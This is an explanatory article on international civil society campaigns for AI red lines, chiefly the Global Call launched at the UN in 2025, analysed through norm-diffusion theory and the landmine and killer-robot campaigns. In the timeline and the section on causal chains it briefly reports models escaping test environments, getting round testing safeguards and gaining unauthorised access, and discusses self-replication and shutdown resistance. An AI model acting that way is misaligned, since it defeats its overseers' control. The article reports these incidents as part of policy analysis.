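# International Civil Society Campaigns for Limits on AI

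## What the campaigns are and what they ask for

International civil society campaigns for limits on AI try, from outside government and business, to get states to agree on what AI must never do or what nobody may do with it. Participants include scientists, Nobel laureates, former presidents, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and some employees of AI companies. The best-known campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, started at the United Nations in September 2025 and asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. Other campaigns call for a treaty on autonomous weapons, a ban on building superintelligence (AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks), or an international body to oversee frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

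### Red lines, letters, declarations and treaties

The campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, defines red lines as specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. A rule that no AI system may decide to launch a nuclear weapon is a red line. Most regulation of technology instead accepts that an activity carries risk and requires somebody to reduce it, for example by making developers test a model's hacking ability before release.

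In practice, people blur the two. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to name thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". That condition lets a company continue past the threshold if its safeguards are good enough. The campaign still counts company safety policies of this kind on its website as examples of red lines starting to operate, which stretches its own definition a good deal.

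Red lines can restrict how people use an AI system or how developers design it. An explainer on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, uses impersonation as an example. A red line on use forbids people to direct an AI system to impersonate someone, even though the system could do it. A red line on behaviour requires the developer to build a system that never passes itself off as human, whatever the user types. The second is much more demanding because the developer has to show before release that the system will comply, which the explainer concedes is probably not possible for developers of today's language models.

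Newspaper reports often confuse three kinds of document. One is the open letter, which private individuals or organisations sign. It can present a demand to governments and journalists, but it places no obligation on anyone.

A political declaration is a public commitment by governments that creates no legal obligation. In Seoul, twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed one on identifying risk thresholds that frontier models should not cross without effective mitigation. A columnist who once helped negotiate a UN declaration wrote in The Star's *An information Armageddon* (2025) that General Assembly decisions are "often nothing more than symbolic gestures". The campaign is more hopeful, and says the 2005 UN Declaration on Human Cloning established a global norm. That claim is generous, since the declaration passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

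A treaty creates obligations in international law only for the states that join it. A state usually signs first and takes on the obligations when it ratifies. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified. The verification body of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997, has overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. AI already has a treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. It commits its parties to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it draws no red lines and leaves each party to assess whether certain uses need a ban.

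A document's signatories are a safer guide to what kind of document it is than its title. Laureates and NGOs have published "declarations", and governments have published a "call".

### Where states meet

The UN General Assembly gives each of the 193 member states one vote. Its resolutions on AI are recommendations, but it can also set up new bodies and start treaty negotiations. In its 2025 session, according to United Nations coverage, the Assembly decided to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Security Council has fifteen members and can make decisions that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto them. American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier models, so the two governments that a binding Council decision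 on AI would affect most could each block it.

Governments hold the AI summits outside the UN. They have met at Bletchley Park in England (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and Delhi (2026), and the summits have produced declarations and voluntary company pledges. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) notes that hosts have been announced through 2028, but the series still has informal structures and an ad hoc secretariat, and each host sets the agenda. A campaign that persuades one host therefore has to start again with the next.

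### The Global Call

Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, announced the Global Call on 22 September 2025, in a speech to the General Assembly's meeting for the UN's eightieth anniversary. China Daily reported that she was one of three guest speakers, alongside the former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and the former Norwegian prime minister Gro Harlem Brundtland. Although the call was launched at the United Nations, it was a private letter, and no UN body voted on it. Three days later, two of the lead organisers discussed red lines on a panel in New York. *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the event, where ministers from Finland and Singapore also spoke.

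Three organisations started the campaign: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris; The Future Society, a non-profit founded in 2014 that advises governments on AI; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The website now lists only CeSIA and The Future Society as its managers.

The Call asks governments for an international agreement on red lines, with enforcement, by the end of 2026, and leaves the choice of red lines to later talks. The form of the agreement is less clear. The launch press release, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), warns of the dangers of not having "binding international rules", while the explainer on the OECD's site refers to a "political agreement". The organisers' timetable is more modest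 than either. It ends 2026 with a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement opening them, so under their plan the treaty would come later.

At the launch the organisers counted more than 200 individual signatories and 70 organisations. Ten months later, at the end of July 2026, the website listed more than 300 individuals and more than 90 organisations, so about two thirds of the individuals had signed before the Call was public. The totals are a poor measure of popular support because the organisers invite only people and bodies "of significant standing or achievement" and review each submission. Some supporters are also counted twice. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check 'Unprecedented Dangers'* says that the NGO's director endorsed the Call both personally and for the organisation.

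Since the launch, the campaign has put much of its effort into meetings. It reports contact with diplomats from over twenty countries and six workshops in five countries within six months. One of the follow-up events was the Athens Roundtable, held in London. It brought together over 140 people from government, industry, universities and civil society, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026).

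### Earlier and later appeals

The Global Call is one in a series of public appeals that began more than a decade ago, and these appeals have become much more frequent in 2026.

- July 2015: AI and robotics researchers ask for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, in a letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit.
- March 2023: The same institute publishes a letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months.
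- May 2023: Hundreds of experts, with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among them, sign a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- October 2023 onwards: Chinese and Western scientists meet in the International Dialogues on AI Safety and, in 2024, propose red lines of their own.
- September 2025: Ressa announces the Global Call.
- October 2025: The Statement on Superintelligence asks for a prohibition on developing it.
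- Early 2026: Over a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urge their own firms to refuse mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, as Anthropic had done in a dispute over a US military contract.
- March 2026: Trade unions, religious groups and AI safety organisations endorse *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), on keeping humans in charge of AI.
- July 2026: More than a dozen Nobel laureates sign a Rome Declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, as Diaz-Maurin (2026) reported in *AI for peace*.
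- September 2026: The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, presses for red lines and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026).
- September 2026: More than 100 AI experts ask for independent oversight of the leading companies, in a letter that Vennavally-Rao (2026) covered in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*.
- September 2026: Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission call for mandatory testing of frontier models, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.
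- October 2026: Some 420 scientists from more than thirty countries ask for an international body to set standards and record failures of control, after several models escaped their test environments, according to CNN Chile's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo*.
- November 2026: A summit in Barbados issues the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity.

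The 2015 letter argued that once one major power built autonomous weapons, they would become cheap and spread everywhere, because unlike nuclear weapons they need no rare materials. Thousands of researchers signed it. The treaty it envisaged does not exist. In September 2026, ministers and UN officials were still asking states to begin negotiating one (Future of Life Institute, *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

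The March 2023 letter gathered more than 30,000 signatures and extensive press coverage. It asked companies to pause, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not. No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. A laboratory that stopped alone would have lost ground to the others, which is one reason later campaigns have asked states for rules that cover every developer at once.

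Some prominent letters of 2026 focused on subjects other than limits on AI. *Nobel Prize winners, former Google CEO sound alarm on AI* (Sunil, 2026) covers a warning about the economy from 200 economists and technology leaders. The "MisAnthropic Statement" of November, described in *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), attacked a single firm ahead of its stock-market listing.

The demands have also shifted toward managing risk. Most of the appeals from the autumn of 2026 ask for testing, standards or an oversight body, though Türk's appeal and the push on autonomous weapons are exceptions. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, at the close of the Bridgetown summit, asked member states for a framework to manage AI risks within a year. He spoke on 23 November, about five weeks before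 the Global Call's deadline, and the date he proposed falls almost a year after that deadline.

### Who takes part

Scientists can tell governments what AI systems do and which prohibitions can be tested. For instance, an inspector can identify an AI copying itself without permission, but "power-seeking" is very hard to define. Scientists have no authority to decide how much risk a society should accept, and they disagree among themselves. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus signed the Global Call but explained in *AI red lines* that he could not fully endorse its claim that AI might "soon" far surpass human abilities.

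Former leaders such as Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia bring experience of negotiation, and serving ministers will probably take their calls. But they hold no office, so they cannot commit their countries to anything.

NGOs do most of the ongoing work. They draft texts, organise meetings and continue after the press has lost interest. They have no vote where states make decisions, often need an invitation to attend, and depend on funding.

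The Global Call's signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. Because company staff know the systems from the inside, their support makes it harder to dismiss the worry as ignorance of the technology, but an employee's signature does not bind the company.

Only governments can adopt a declaration, join a treaty or turn either into national law. They can also refuse. President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that his country would have no part in a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). UN officials such as Guterres and Türk can publicly press states and raise issues with them, but they cannot make the rules.

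### The tasks of a campaign

A campaign's work runs roughly in this order. Organisers first work out how outside pressure could change what a state does, so that they know which states to press and how. They then look for a model, usually the campaigns against landmines or killer robots. They have to write the demand before they recruit, because supporters need a text to sign. They need different approaches to recruit laureates and former leaders, political camps that dislike each other, and company staff who could lose their jobs. A campaign that wants votes in the UN General Assembly also needs people from Africa, Asia and Latin America among those who run it. All of this costs money, and accepting it from some donors can compromise a campaign's independence. Organisers then choose whether to press the demand at the UN, at a summit or with a smaller group of willing states. The last step,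 and probably the hardest, is to find out whether the campaign led any government to do something it would not have done anyway.

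## How outside pressure is supposed to change what states do

*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats states as the final judges of international rules on AI and civil society as one of several groups that might influence them indirectly. Most of the theory about how that influence works comes from two 1998 texts that the political scientist Kathryn Sikkink co-wrote. *Activists Beyond Borders*, a book with Margaret Keck, explains what activists do. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, with Martha Finnemore, explains how a new standard of behaviour then spreads from state to state. Both draw mainly on campaigns against harms that had already happened, such as slavery and torture, while several AI red lines concern harms that have not happened yet.

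### Four tactics

Keck and Sikkink use the term "transnational advocacy network" for activists, experts and officials in several countries who share values and information and work together to put pressure on states. Such a network cannot force a government to do anything, so it relies on four tactics.

Information politics means finding facts that could change a decision and getting them quickly to whoever makes it. Human rights groups did this with testimony from prisoners and their families, which they could gather without the consent of those accused of abuse. It is harder with AI because the companies hold most of the evidence, and researchers usually cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's consent. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* relies partly on assessments by Anthropic and OpenAI to argue that action in 2026 is urgent. In 2025, both companies rated the risk of biological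 misuse of their newest models as medium to high.

Symbolic politics uses an event, an image or a person to make a distant problem easier to understand. Maria Ressa's speech at the UN's anniversary meeting linked the campaign to a famous person but did not show what the harm looks like.

Leverage politics means persuading someone stronger to apply pressure. The leverage can be material, as when a donor threatens to withhold aid, or moral, as when a government fears embarrassment in front of others.

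Accountability politics means holding a government to its own promises, and AI campaigns probably have more material for this than for other kinds of pressure. In 2021 all UNESCO member states adopted a recommendation that opposes using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Campaigners can ask any of these governments what it has done to comply. The companies' promises in Seoul are less useful because they are conditional.

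### The boomerang and the great powers

Keck and Sikkink's best-known idea is the boomerang pattern. A group demands something of its own government, which ignores it or arrests its members. The group then sends its evidence to NGOs abroad, which persuade their own governments or an international organisation to press the first government. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* summarises the route as local, then international, then local again. Argentina in the 1970s is one of the book's main cases. Relatives of people the military had abducted took their evidence to groups such as Amnesty International, and the United States later cut military aid.

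The last step works only if the outside governments control something the target wants. Argentina's generals wanted weapons and credit. Hardly any state can withhold something comparable from the United States or China, and many of the states that might try depend on one of them for protection, trade or AI itself. Moral leverage over the United States does not look promising either, because President Trump's speech to the General Assembly showed a government that is proud of refusing and therefore difficult to shame.

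Campaigners still have some ways to apply pressure. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that little changes early in a norm's life without strong domestic movements, so American voters and state legislatures may matter more than foreign ministers. In China, where independent groups cannot campaign freely, the realistic channel is probably scholars whom officials already consult. Xue Lan and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing signed the Global Call. Campaign networks can also press companies directly, as American environmentalists did with McDonald's over its packaging. And an AI developer that wants European customers has to respect the EU's bans on certain uses, even if the US government opposes them.

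The boomerang therefore looks weak for red lines on how frontier developers build their models, but stronger for those on use, which other states can enforce in their own markets.

The Global Call also started internationally rather than with local groups. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes campaigns that international NGOs start themselves after meeting an obstacle in international policy, and bring to local partners only later. In the ordinary boomerang, the people who suffer have asked the NGOs for help, which makes the NGOs at least somewhat accountable to them. An NGO that starts a campaign on its own initiative can't cite such a request when a diplomat asks whom it represents, so it needs another answer.

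### Bodily harm and a short causal chain

Keck and Sikkink found that networks do best with issues of bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people, especially when a short causal chain leads to someone responsible. Issues of legal equality of opportunity also work well, which helps explain the success of women's suffrage. In one of their comparisons, activists persuaded many people that the World Bank was to blame for the damage from projects it funded, but had much less success blaming the International Monetary Fund for hunger in countries that borrowed from it, because the causal chain was longer and harder to see. Finnemore and Sikkink note that many of the people who campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage also campaigned against alcohol, but the temperance campaign never reached enough countries to succeed.

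The red lines that the Global Call gives as examples vary a lot on this test.

| Proposed red line | Who suffers | From decision to harm |
|---|---|---|
| AI that generates child sexual abuse images | Children, some of them identifiable | A user asks for the image and the system makes it |
| Weapons that kill without meaningful human control | The people they hit | A commander deploys the weapon and it selects a target |
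| AI that passes itself off as human | People it deceives, who rarely suffer bodily harm | An operator hides what the system is and a user believes it |
| AI that copies itself without authorisation | No particular group | A developer trains the system, it copies itself, people fail to stop it, and the copies do damage later |
| AI that nobody can shut down | Potentially everyone | Control fails first, and the harm depends on what the system does next |

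Child abuse images meet both conditions. A line against them also extends a prohibition that most countries already have, and Finnemore and Sikkink report that new norms benefit from such a link, as the ban on chemical weapons did from an older ban on poison. Autonomous weapons clearly involve bodily harm, but the chain of responsibility is unclear. If a machine picks the target, the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer can each blame somebody else. Campaigners use this as an argument for a ban, and the Global Call includes a demand for "clear human accountability".

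Self-replication and loss of control are hard to campaign on because a campaigner has to explain several steps, some of which experts dispute, and has no victim to point to. Real incidents can shorten the explanation. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the President of the Republic of Finland and other leaders, mentions AI systems that got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, though such incidents are still far less tangible than a bodily injury.

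National law shows a similar pattern. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that these countries, which are important in AI but don't lead it, mostly prohibit certain uses of general-purpose AI and seldom prohibit capabilities. About half of the prohibitions on use are in binding law, and about half specify a way to detect violations. The international debate on red lines, by contrast, is largely about capabilities. Keck and Sikkink's theory would predict this pattern, but a simpler explanation may be just as good. A country without frontier developers has no domestic company to stop from training a dangerous model, and few countries have the staff to test one.

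The two conditions, a short causal chain and identifiable victims, are not strict requirements either. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chemicals that escaped from products such as spray cans, damaged the upper atmosphere and led to skin cancer many years later. Scientists had documented that chain, and industry could develop substitutes. The red line on nuclear weapons that the United States and China both accept has no victims. Presumably each government accepted it because it feared the outcome for itself. Campaigns about loss of control would probably do better to appeal to that sort of fear than to sympathy.

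### The three stages of a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. A norm differs from a habit because states that break it meet disapproval. Their "norm life cycle" describes how a norm emerges, spreads rapidly after a tipping point (the "norm cascade") and is finally taken for granted.

In the first stage, norm entrepreneurs, who are people with strong convictions about what is proper, try to persuade governments. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who witnessed the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped to found the Red Cross and promote the first Geneva Convention. Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from and a way of describing the problem that other people will adopt. They also have to displace existing ideas. Dunant had to convince commanders that captured medical staff were not spoils of war, and AI campaigners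 face the belief, shared by many voters, that a country should win a technological race.

In the norm cascade, governments adopt the norm even when nobody at home is demanding it. They want to look legitimate, to belong among states they regard as peers, or to think well of themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink expect governments insecure about their international standing to be the most eager to adopt it. A campaign for AI red lines might therefore approach middle-sized countries that want a role in AI but do not have one.

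By the third stage, people no longer argue about the norm. Professional training is a large part of the reason, because doctors, soldiers and lawyers absorb norms as they learn their jobs. For AI, the equivalent would be an engineer who never considers releasing a system without a reliable way to shut it down, and who would be puzzled if a manager suggested it.

Finnemore and Sikkink's fullest example is women's suffrage. Twenty states gave women the vote between the Seneca Falls convention in the United States in 1848 and 1930, and none did so without strong pressure from women's organisations at home. About forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, many without that pressure. Later campaigns have been faster. The one against landmines took about five years, and the Global Call allowed fifteen months.

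### A third of the world's states

Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that a norm rarely reaches a tipping point before one third of all states adopt it. In 1930, twenty states had women's suffrage, about a third of the total. By May 1997, about sixty states supported the landmine ban, again roughly a third, and about twice as many signed the treaty that December.

The leaders' call of September 2026 launched with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Press reports of 21 countries may have counted Finland twice, since its president and prime minister both signed. The 20 countries make up about 10 per cent of the UN's 193 members, and about 45 more would have to join to reach a third. The call contains no prohibition, so even then those states would not have adopted a red line.

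The threshold is also a less reliable guide than it sounds. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody has explained why norms tip or how to predict when they will, so organisers should not expect the sixty-fifth state to trigger wider adoption. The result also depends heavily on what counts as support. For suffrage, they counted states that had granted women the vote, but for landmines they counted governments that supported a ban. If a vote for a recommendation is enough, the red line on mass surveillance passed the threshold in a single day in 2021, when every UNESCO member adopted it, yet governments have gone on using AI for surveillance.

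Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if a norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state's support. Britain and France were critical to the landmine ban because they produced landmines, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. Moral stature can also make a state critical, as with South Africa under Nelson Mandela. The United States and China are the critical states for red lines on frontier models, and neither was on the September list. Many more states are critical to stopping AI-generated child abuse images, because anyone with a suitable downloaded model can make them at home.

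Finnemore and Sikkink think a norm can spread without every critical state agreeing to it, and they point out that the landmine ban spread even though the United States stayed out. Opposition from a great power can even help, since some governments joined the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions early to be recognized as leaders.

Each country that gives up landmines makes some fields safer, whatever other countries do. But if one uncontrolled AI system could do damage across borders, a single country that permits its development could defeat the purpose of a ban for everyone. A treaty without the great powers could therefore do real good on uses of AI, but very little about loss of control.

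Recent writing on AI governance runs into the same difficulty. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay, identifies the lack of red lines as the main global gap, particularly for AI that people could not control or contain. It also discusses a proposal to let small groups of like-minded states settle the norms first, even if this fragments the rules. This would be a sensible first step, but it leaves open how such a group would bring in the United States and China.

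### Successes, opponents and gatekeepers

Scholars developed the theory largely from campaigns that succeeded. Bloomfield (2015), in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, argues that this distorted later research, because scholars mostly studied norms that had spread, looked at resistance only where it had failed, and so implied that resistance usually fails. Finnemore and Sikkink do write, however, that many norms never reach a tipping point, and they discuss the failure of temperance. A better test of the theory is a campaign that met most of its conditions for success. Solovyeva and Hynek (2023), in *When stigmatization does not work*, examined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots after ten years and found no international regime that banned autonomous weapons or even purposefully regulated them, despite the campaign's resources and support. This suggests that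 a focus on bodily harm may help a campaign but is not enough. They connect the failure with "over-securitization", roughly the habit of presenting an issue as a grave security threat. If they are right, opening an AI campaign with human extinction is risky.

Bloomfield contributes the idea of the norm antipreneur, someone who defends the status quo against a new norm. Campaigners have to show that a problem exists and then offer a workable solution. An antipreneur can defeat them at either stage, by calling the problem exaggerated or the solution untested. Procedures such as vetoes, consensus rules and budget committees also help antipreneurs. When UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon wanted a special adviser on the responsibility to protect populations from atrocities, it took about four years to get the post and some related funding past opponents in the General Assembly.

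These advantages can shift from one side to the other. The International Whaling Commission needs a three-quarters majority to change its catch limits, which at first protected the whaling countries. Opponents of whaling brought in new members, the total rose from 17 in 1979 to 39 in 1982, and the enlarged commission cut the commercial quota to zero. Japan then needed three quarters of the votes to reverse the decision, which Bloomfield estimated in 2015 would take about 45 more pro-whaling members. The voting rule could not stop Japan from leaving the commission in 2019 and resuming commercial whaling.

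No binding international red line on AI exists, so opponents only have to prevent one. However, Bloomfield's argument applies best to norms backed by a treaty or long practice, while the opponents' position is fairly new and no treaty gives anyone a right to build whatever model they like. Opponents appeal to state sovereignty because it is long established. They can also shift the debate to fairness. Bloomfield recounts how actors in developing countries largely defeated a campaign for global labour standards by describing it as a new form of protectionism. Opponents could say the same of a ban on advanced AI promoted by organisers in Paris and California.

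According to research that Bloomfield cites, people usually keep an old policy even after it has failed badly, unless a credible alternative with some support is already available. Campaigners who hope that an AI accident will change minds therefore need the text of an alternative, and a few governments that support it, before the accident happens.

A proposal may also fail before any government hears of it. The political scientist Charli Carpenter studies gatekeepers, the large, well-connected organisations whose decision to adopt an issue largely determines whether others follow. For *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014), Carpenter and colleagues ran focus groups with practitioners in human security, which covers threats to people rather than states. Participants named five influences on the choice of issues: who proposes an issue, who might adopt it, the political context, the nature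 of the issue and relations within the network. The last two came up most consistently when participants judged specific proposals. So a serious problem can go without a campaign because taking it up would be awkward for gatekeepers. Academics had warned about autonomous weapons since 2004, but NGOs formed a campaign only after Human Rights Watch called for a ban in 2012.

The Global Call does not list Human Rights Watch or Amnesty International among its signatory organisations. Their absence probably matters little for a launch, since AI was on the UN's agenda anyway and former presidents can get meetings without these groups' help. It could matter a good deal more in a negotiation that lasts for years, because both groups have long experience of treaties and staff in many capitals.

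Arguments over a norm continue after states adopt it. Wiener (2020) distinguishes fundamental principles from organising principles and from the specific standards that put them into practice, and most disputes concern the standards. Hardly any government would speak against human control of AI, but governments would disagree about which test shows that a model can copy itself, who runs the test and what score counts as a violation. A count of supporters can hide these disagreements. Wiener argues that international rules become more legitimate when everyone with a stake has regular access to such disputes. Bloomfield is more concerned about their effect on new norms, because a norm grows stronger as precedents accumulate, and an opponent who disputes every application can stop the first precedents from forming. A red line would therefore benefit from an early, unambiguous case that many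 governments condemn together.

### How to recognise each stage

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest examining how governments justify themselves. When the United States explained why it still needed landmines in Korea, it showed that it recognised a norm against them, since otherwise it would have had no need to explain. Such justifications are useful evidence of a norm because they appear before behaviour changes.

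A red line is in the first stage while its main advocates are campaigners and experts. A few governments may support it, usually because of pressure at home, but the others feel no need to respond. The red line on self-replication appears to be at this stage. Chinese and Western scientists have endorsed it, but governments legislate mostly on how AI is used.

As the tipping point approaches, dozens of states, including at least one critical state, back a specific prohibition in a formal vote, in national law or in a request for negotiations. The line on nuclear weapons has developed in an unusual order, with two critical states supporting it before anywhere near a third of the world's states had made a comparable commitment.

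In a cascade, governments with no domestic campaign start to sign, and many adopt the rule at around the same time. Governments that still refuse ask for an exception instead of attacking the rule. In the last stage, developers learn the prohibition as part of their training and officials no longer debate it, so the campaign has nothing left to do. The general ban on child abuse material is close to that point in much of the world, although not every country has extended it to AI-generated images.

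By this test, the American position in September 2026 puts red lines on frontier AI in the first stage, because President Trump rejected the very idea of international control. If an American official instead said that the United States allows self-replicating systems only for defensive research in sealed laboratories, that would be good evidence that a norm had begun to form, even if the policy disappointed campaigners.

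## Borrowing the method of the landmine and killer-robot campaigns

Campaigners who want states to ban something often study humanitarian disarmament, which seeks to ban weapons because of the harm they do to people rather than to balance military power. NGOs and friendly governments used this approach to get treaties against landmines in 1997, cluster munitions in 2008 and nuclear weapons in 2017. The Stop Killer Robots coalition has applied it to autonomous weapons since 2013 but has no treaty yet. The coalition's experience is probably the closest precedent for a campaign on frontier AI, since its campaign also concerns software and faces American opposition.

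### The method, as the landmine campaign used it

Six NGOs founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Later campaigns have treated what it did as a procedure, roughly as follows.

1. Document the harm to people. Surgeons, deminers and human rights researchers recorded amputations and deaths in countries such as Cambodia, and showed that mines went on killing civilians long after a war had ended.
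2. Stigmatise the weapon. Campaigners refused to discuss how an army might use mines responsibly. They argued that no decent army would use them at all, which left governments to explain why they needed them.
3. Form one coalition with one demand. More than a thousand organisations eventually joined, and all of them asked for a ban on use, production, stockpiling and transfer, with no exceptions.
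4. Find a core group, the small set of governments that lead a treaty effort alongside campaigners. Austria, Belgium, Canada, Norway and South Africa were among them.
5. Leave a blocked forum. Governments had been discussing mines in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which they attach protocols on particular weapons. It works by the consensus rule, under which a decision passes only if no participating state objects. In May 1996 it produced only somewhat tighter restrictions. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a ban.
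6. Negotiate without the large powers. At the final talks in Oslo in September 1997, a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea. The other governments refused, and it stayed out.

In December 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty, which entered into force in March 1999. China and Russia have never joined either.

Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, many of which don't explode until somebody touches them. Israel's use of them in southern Lebanon in 2006 left perhaps hundreds of thousands unexploded among villages and fields. That November, a CCW conference declined to open negotiations on a ban, and on its last day Norway announced that it would host talks elsewhere. In Dublin in May 2008, 107 states adopted a convention, and 94 signed it that December. Britain had hoped to keep some of its cluster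 munitions but gave them up in the last days of the talks.

The nuclear campaign also began with the harm the weapons cause. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted three conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what a nuclear explosion would do to people, and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) organised the NGOs. The supporting governments then went to the UN General Assembly, where a majority vote could open negotiations. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the treaty. The Netherlands voted against, Singapore abstained and none of the nine nuclear-armed states took part. More than seventy states have since joined, none of them nuclear-armed.

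### How much the NGOs caused

In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), the political scientist Richard Price argued that the landmine campaigners put mines on the agenda, connected them with the older taboo on weapons such as poison gas, and shifted the burden of proof to the armies that wanted to keep them. Kenneth Anderson, a lawyer who had directed the arms division of Human Rights Watch, accepted in 2000 that the NGOs mattered but denied that they spoke for the people of the world. Anderson argued that the NGOs and the friendly governments had given each other a legitimacy that no voters had given the NGOs.

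The treaty itself also has rival explanations. Elections in Britain and France in the spring of 1997 brought in governments that supported a ban. The Cold War was over, and mines were cheap weapons of limited use. In 1996 fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who led coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War, told President Clinton in an open letter that the United States could do without mines.

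The nuclear treaty helps separate these explanations. Its campaigners followed the same steps, won a Nobel Peace Prize as the landmine campaigners had, and got the same number of states to back the text. No government that owned nuclear weapons gave any up as a result, whereas dozens of governments that owned mines destroyed them. So the NGOs probably deserve much of the credit for the mine ban's speed and lack of exceptions, but the low value of mines seems to better explain why so many governments that owned them agreed to the ban.

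### The members that left

Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced in 2025 that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty, and had all left by the end of February 2026. All five border Russia, which has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012. In March 2025 Lithuania also became the first state to leave the cluster munitions convention. Ukraine could not leave the mine ban, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the withdrawing state is at war. In July 2025 it told the other members that it was suspending the treaty instead, which the treaty does not provide for.

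About 160 states remain members, and the treaty has achieved much of its purpose. According to the campaign's own monitoring, mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured about 25 people a day in 1999 and about nine a day in 2013. Casualties have since risen again, to more than 6,000 in 2024, or about 16 a day. Many were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the treaty.

The withdrawals are bad news for anyone hoping to ban a technology while a rival keeps it. The states that withdrew were democracies and long-standing members with no stockpiles, and Finnemore and Sikkink's norm life cycle would have placed them among the states that no longer questioned the norm. They reconsidered within about three years of a neighbour invading Ukraine. A government that feared losing an AI race could presumably change its mind faster, because it would not need to rebuild a stockpile.

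### Stop Killer Robots from 2012 to 2026

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. A coalition of NGOs launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013, five months after Human Rights Watch called for a ban on such weapons. Its founders included Jody Williams, who had coordinated the landmine campaign.

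The coalition quickly got its issue into the CCW, where governments held a first informal meeting in May 2014 and a formal expert group started work in 2017. In 2019 governments agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles, but a 2021 review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate. During these years the coalition made its demand more precise. It had first asked for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and later asked for a ban on systems that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, with regulation of the rest. The new demand was easier to defend technically, but it was not as simple to state as the landmine campaign's had been.

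Supporters opened a second route in 2023 by taking a resolution to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the ICRC also asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. In the CCW, governments told the expert group to draft, by consensus, elements of an instrument. The Dutch chair revised a "rolling text" over successive sessions. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 42 countries that called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and 76 a year later. Automated Decision Research is the coalition's own monitoring team, but it publishes the statements behind its count.

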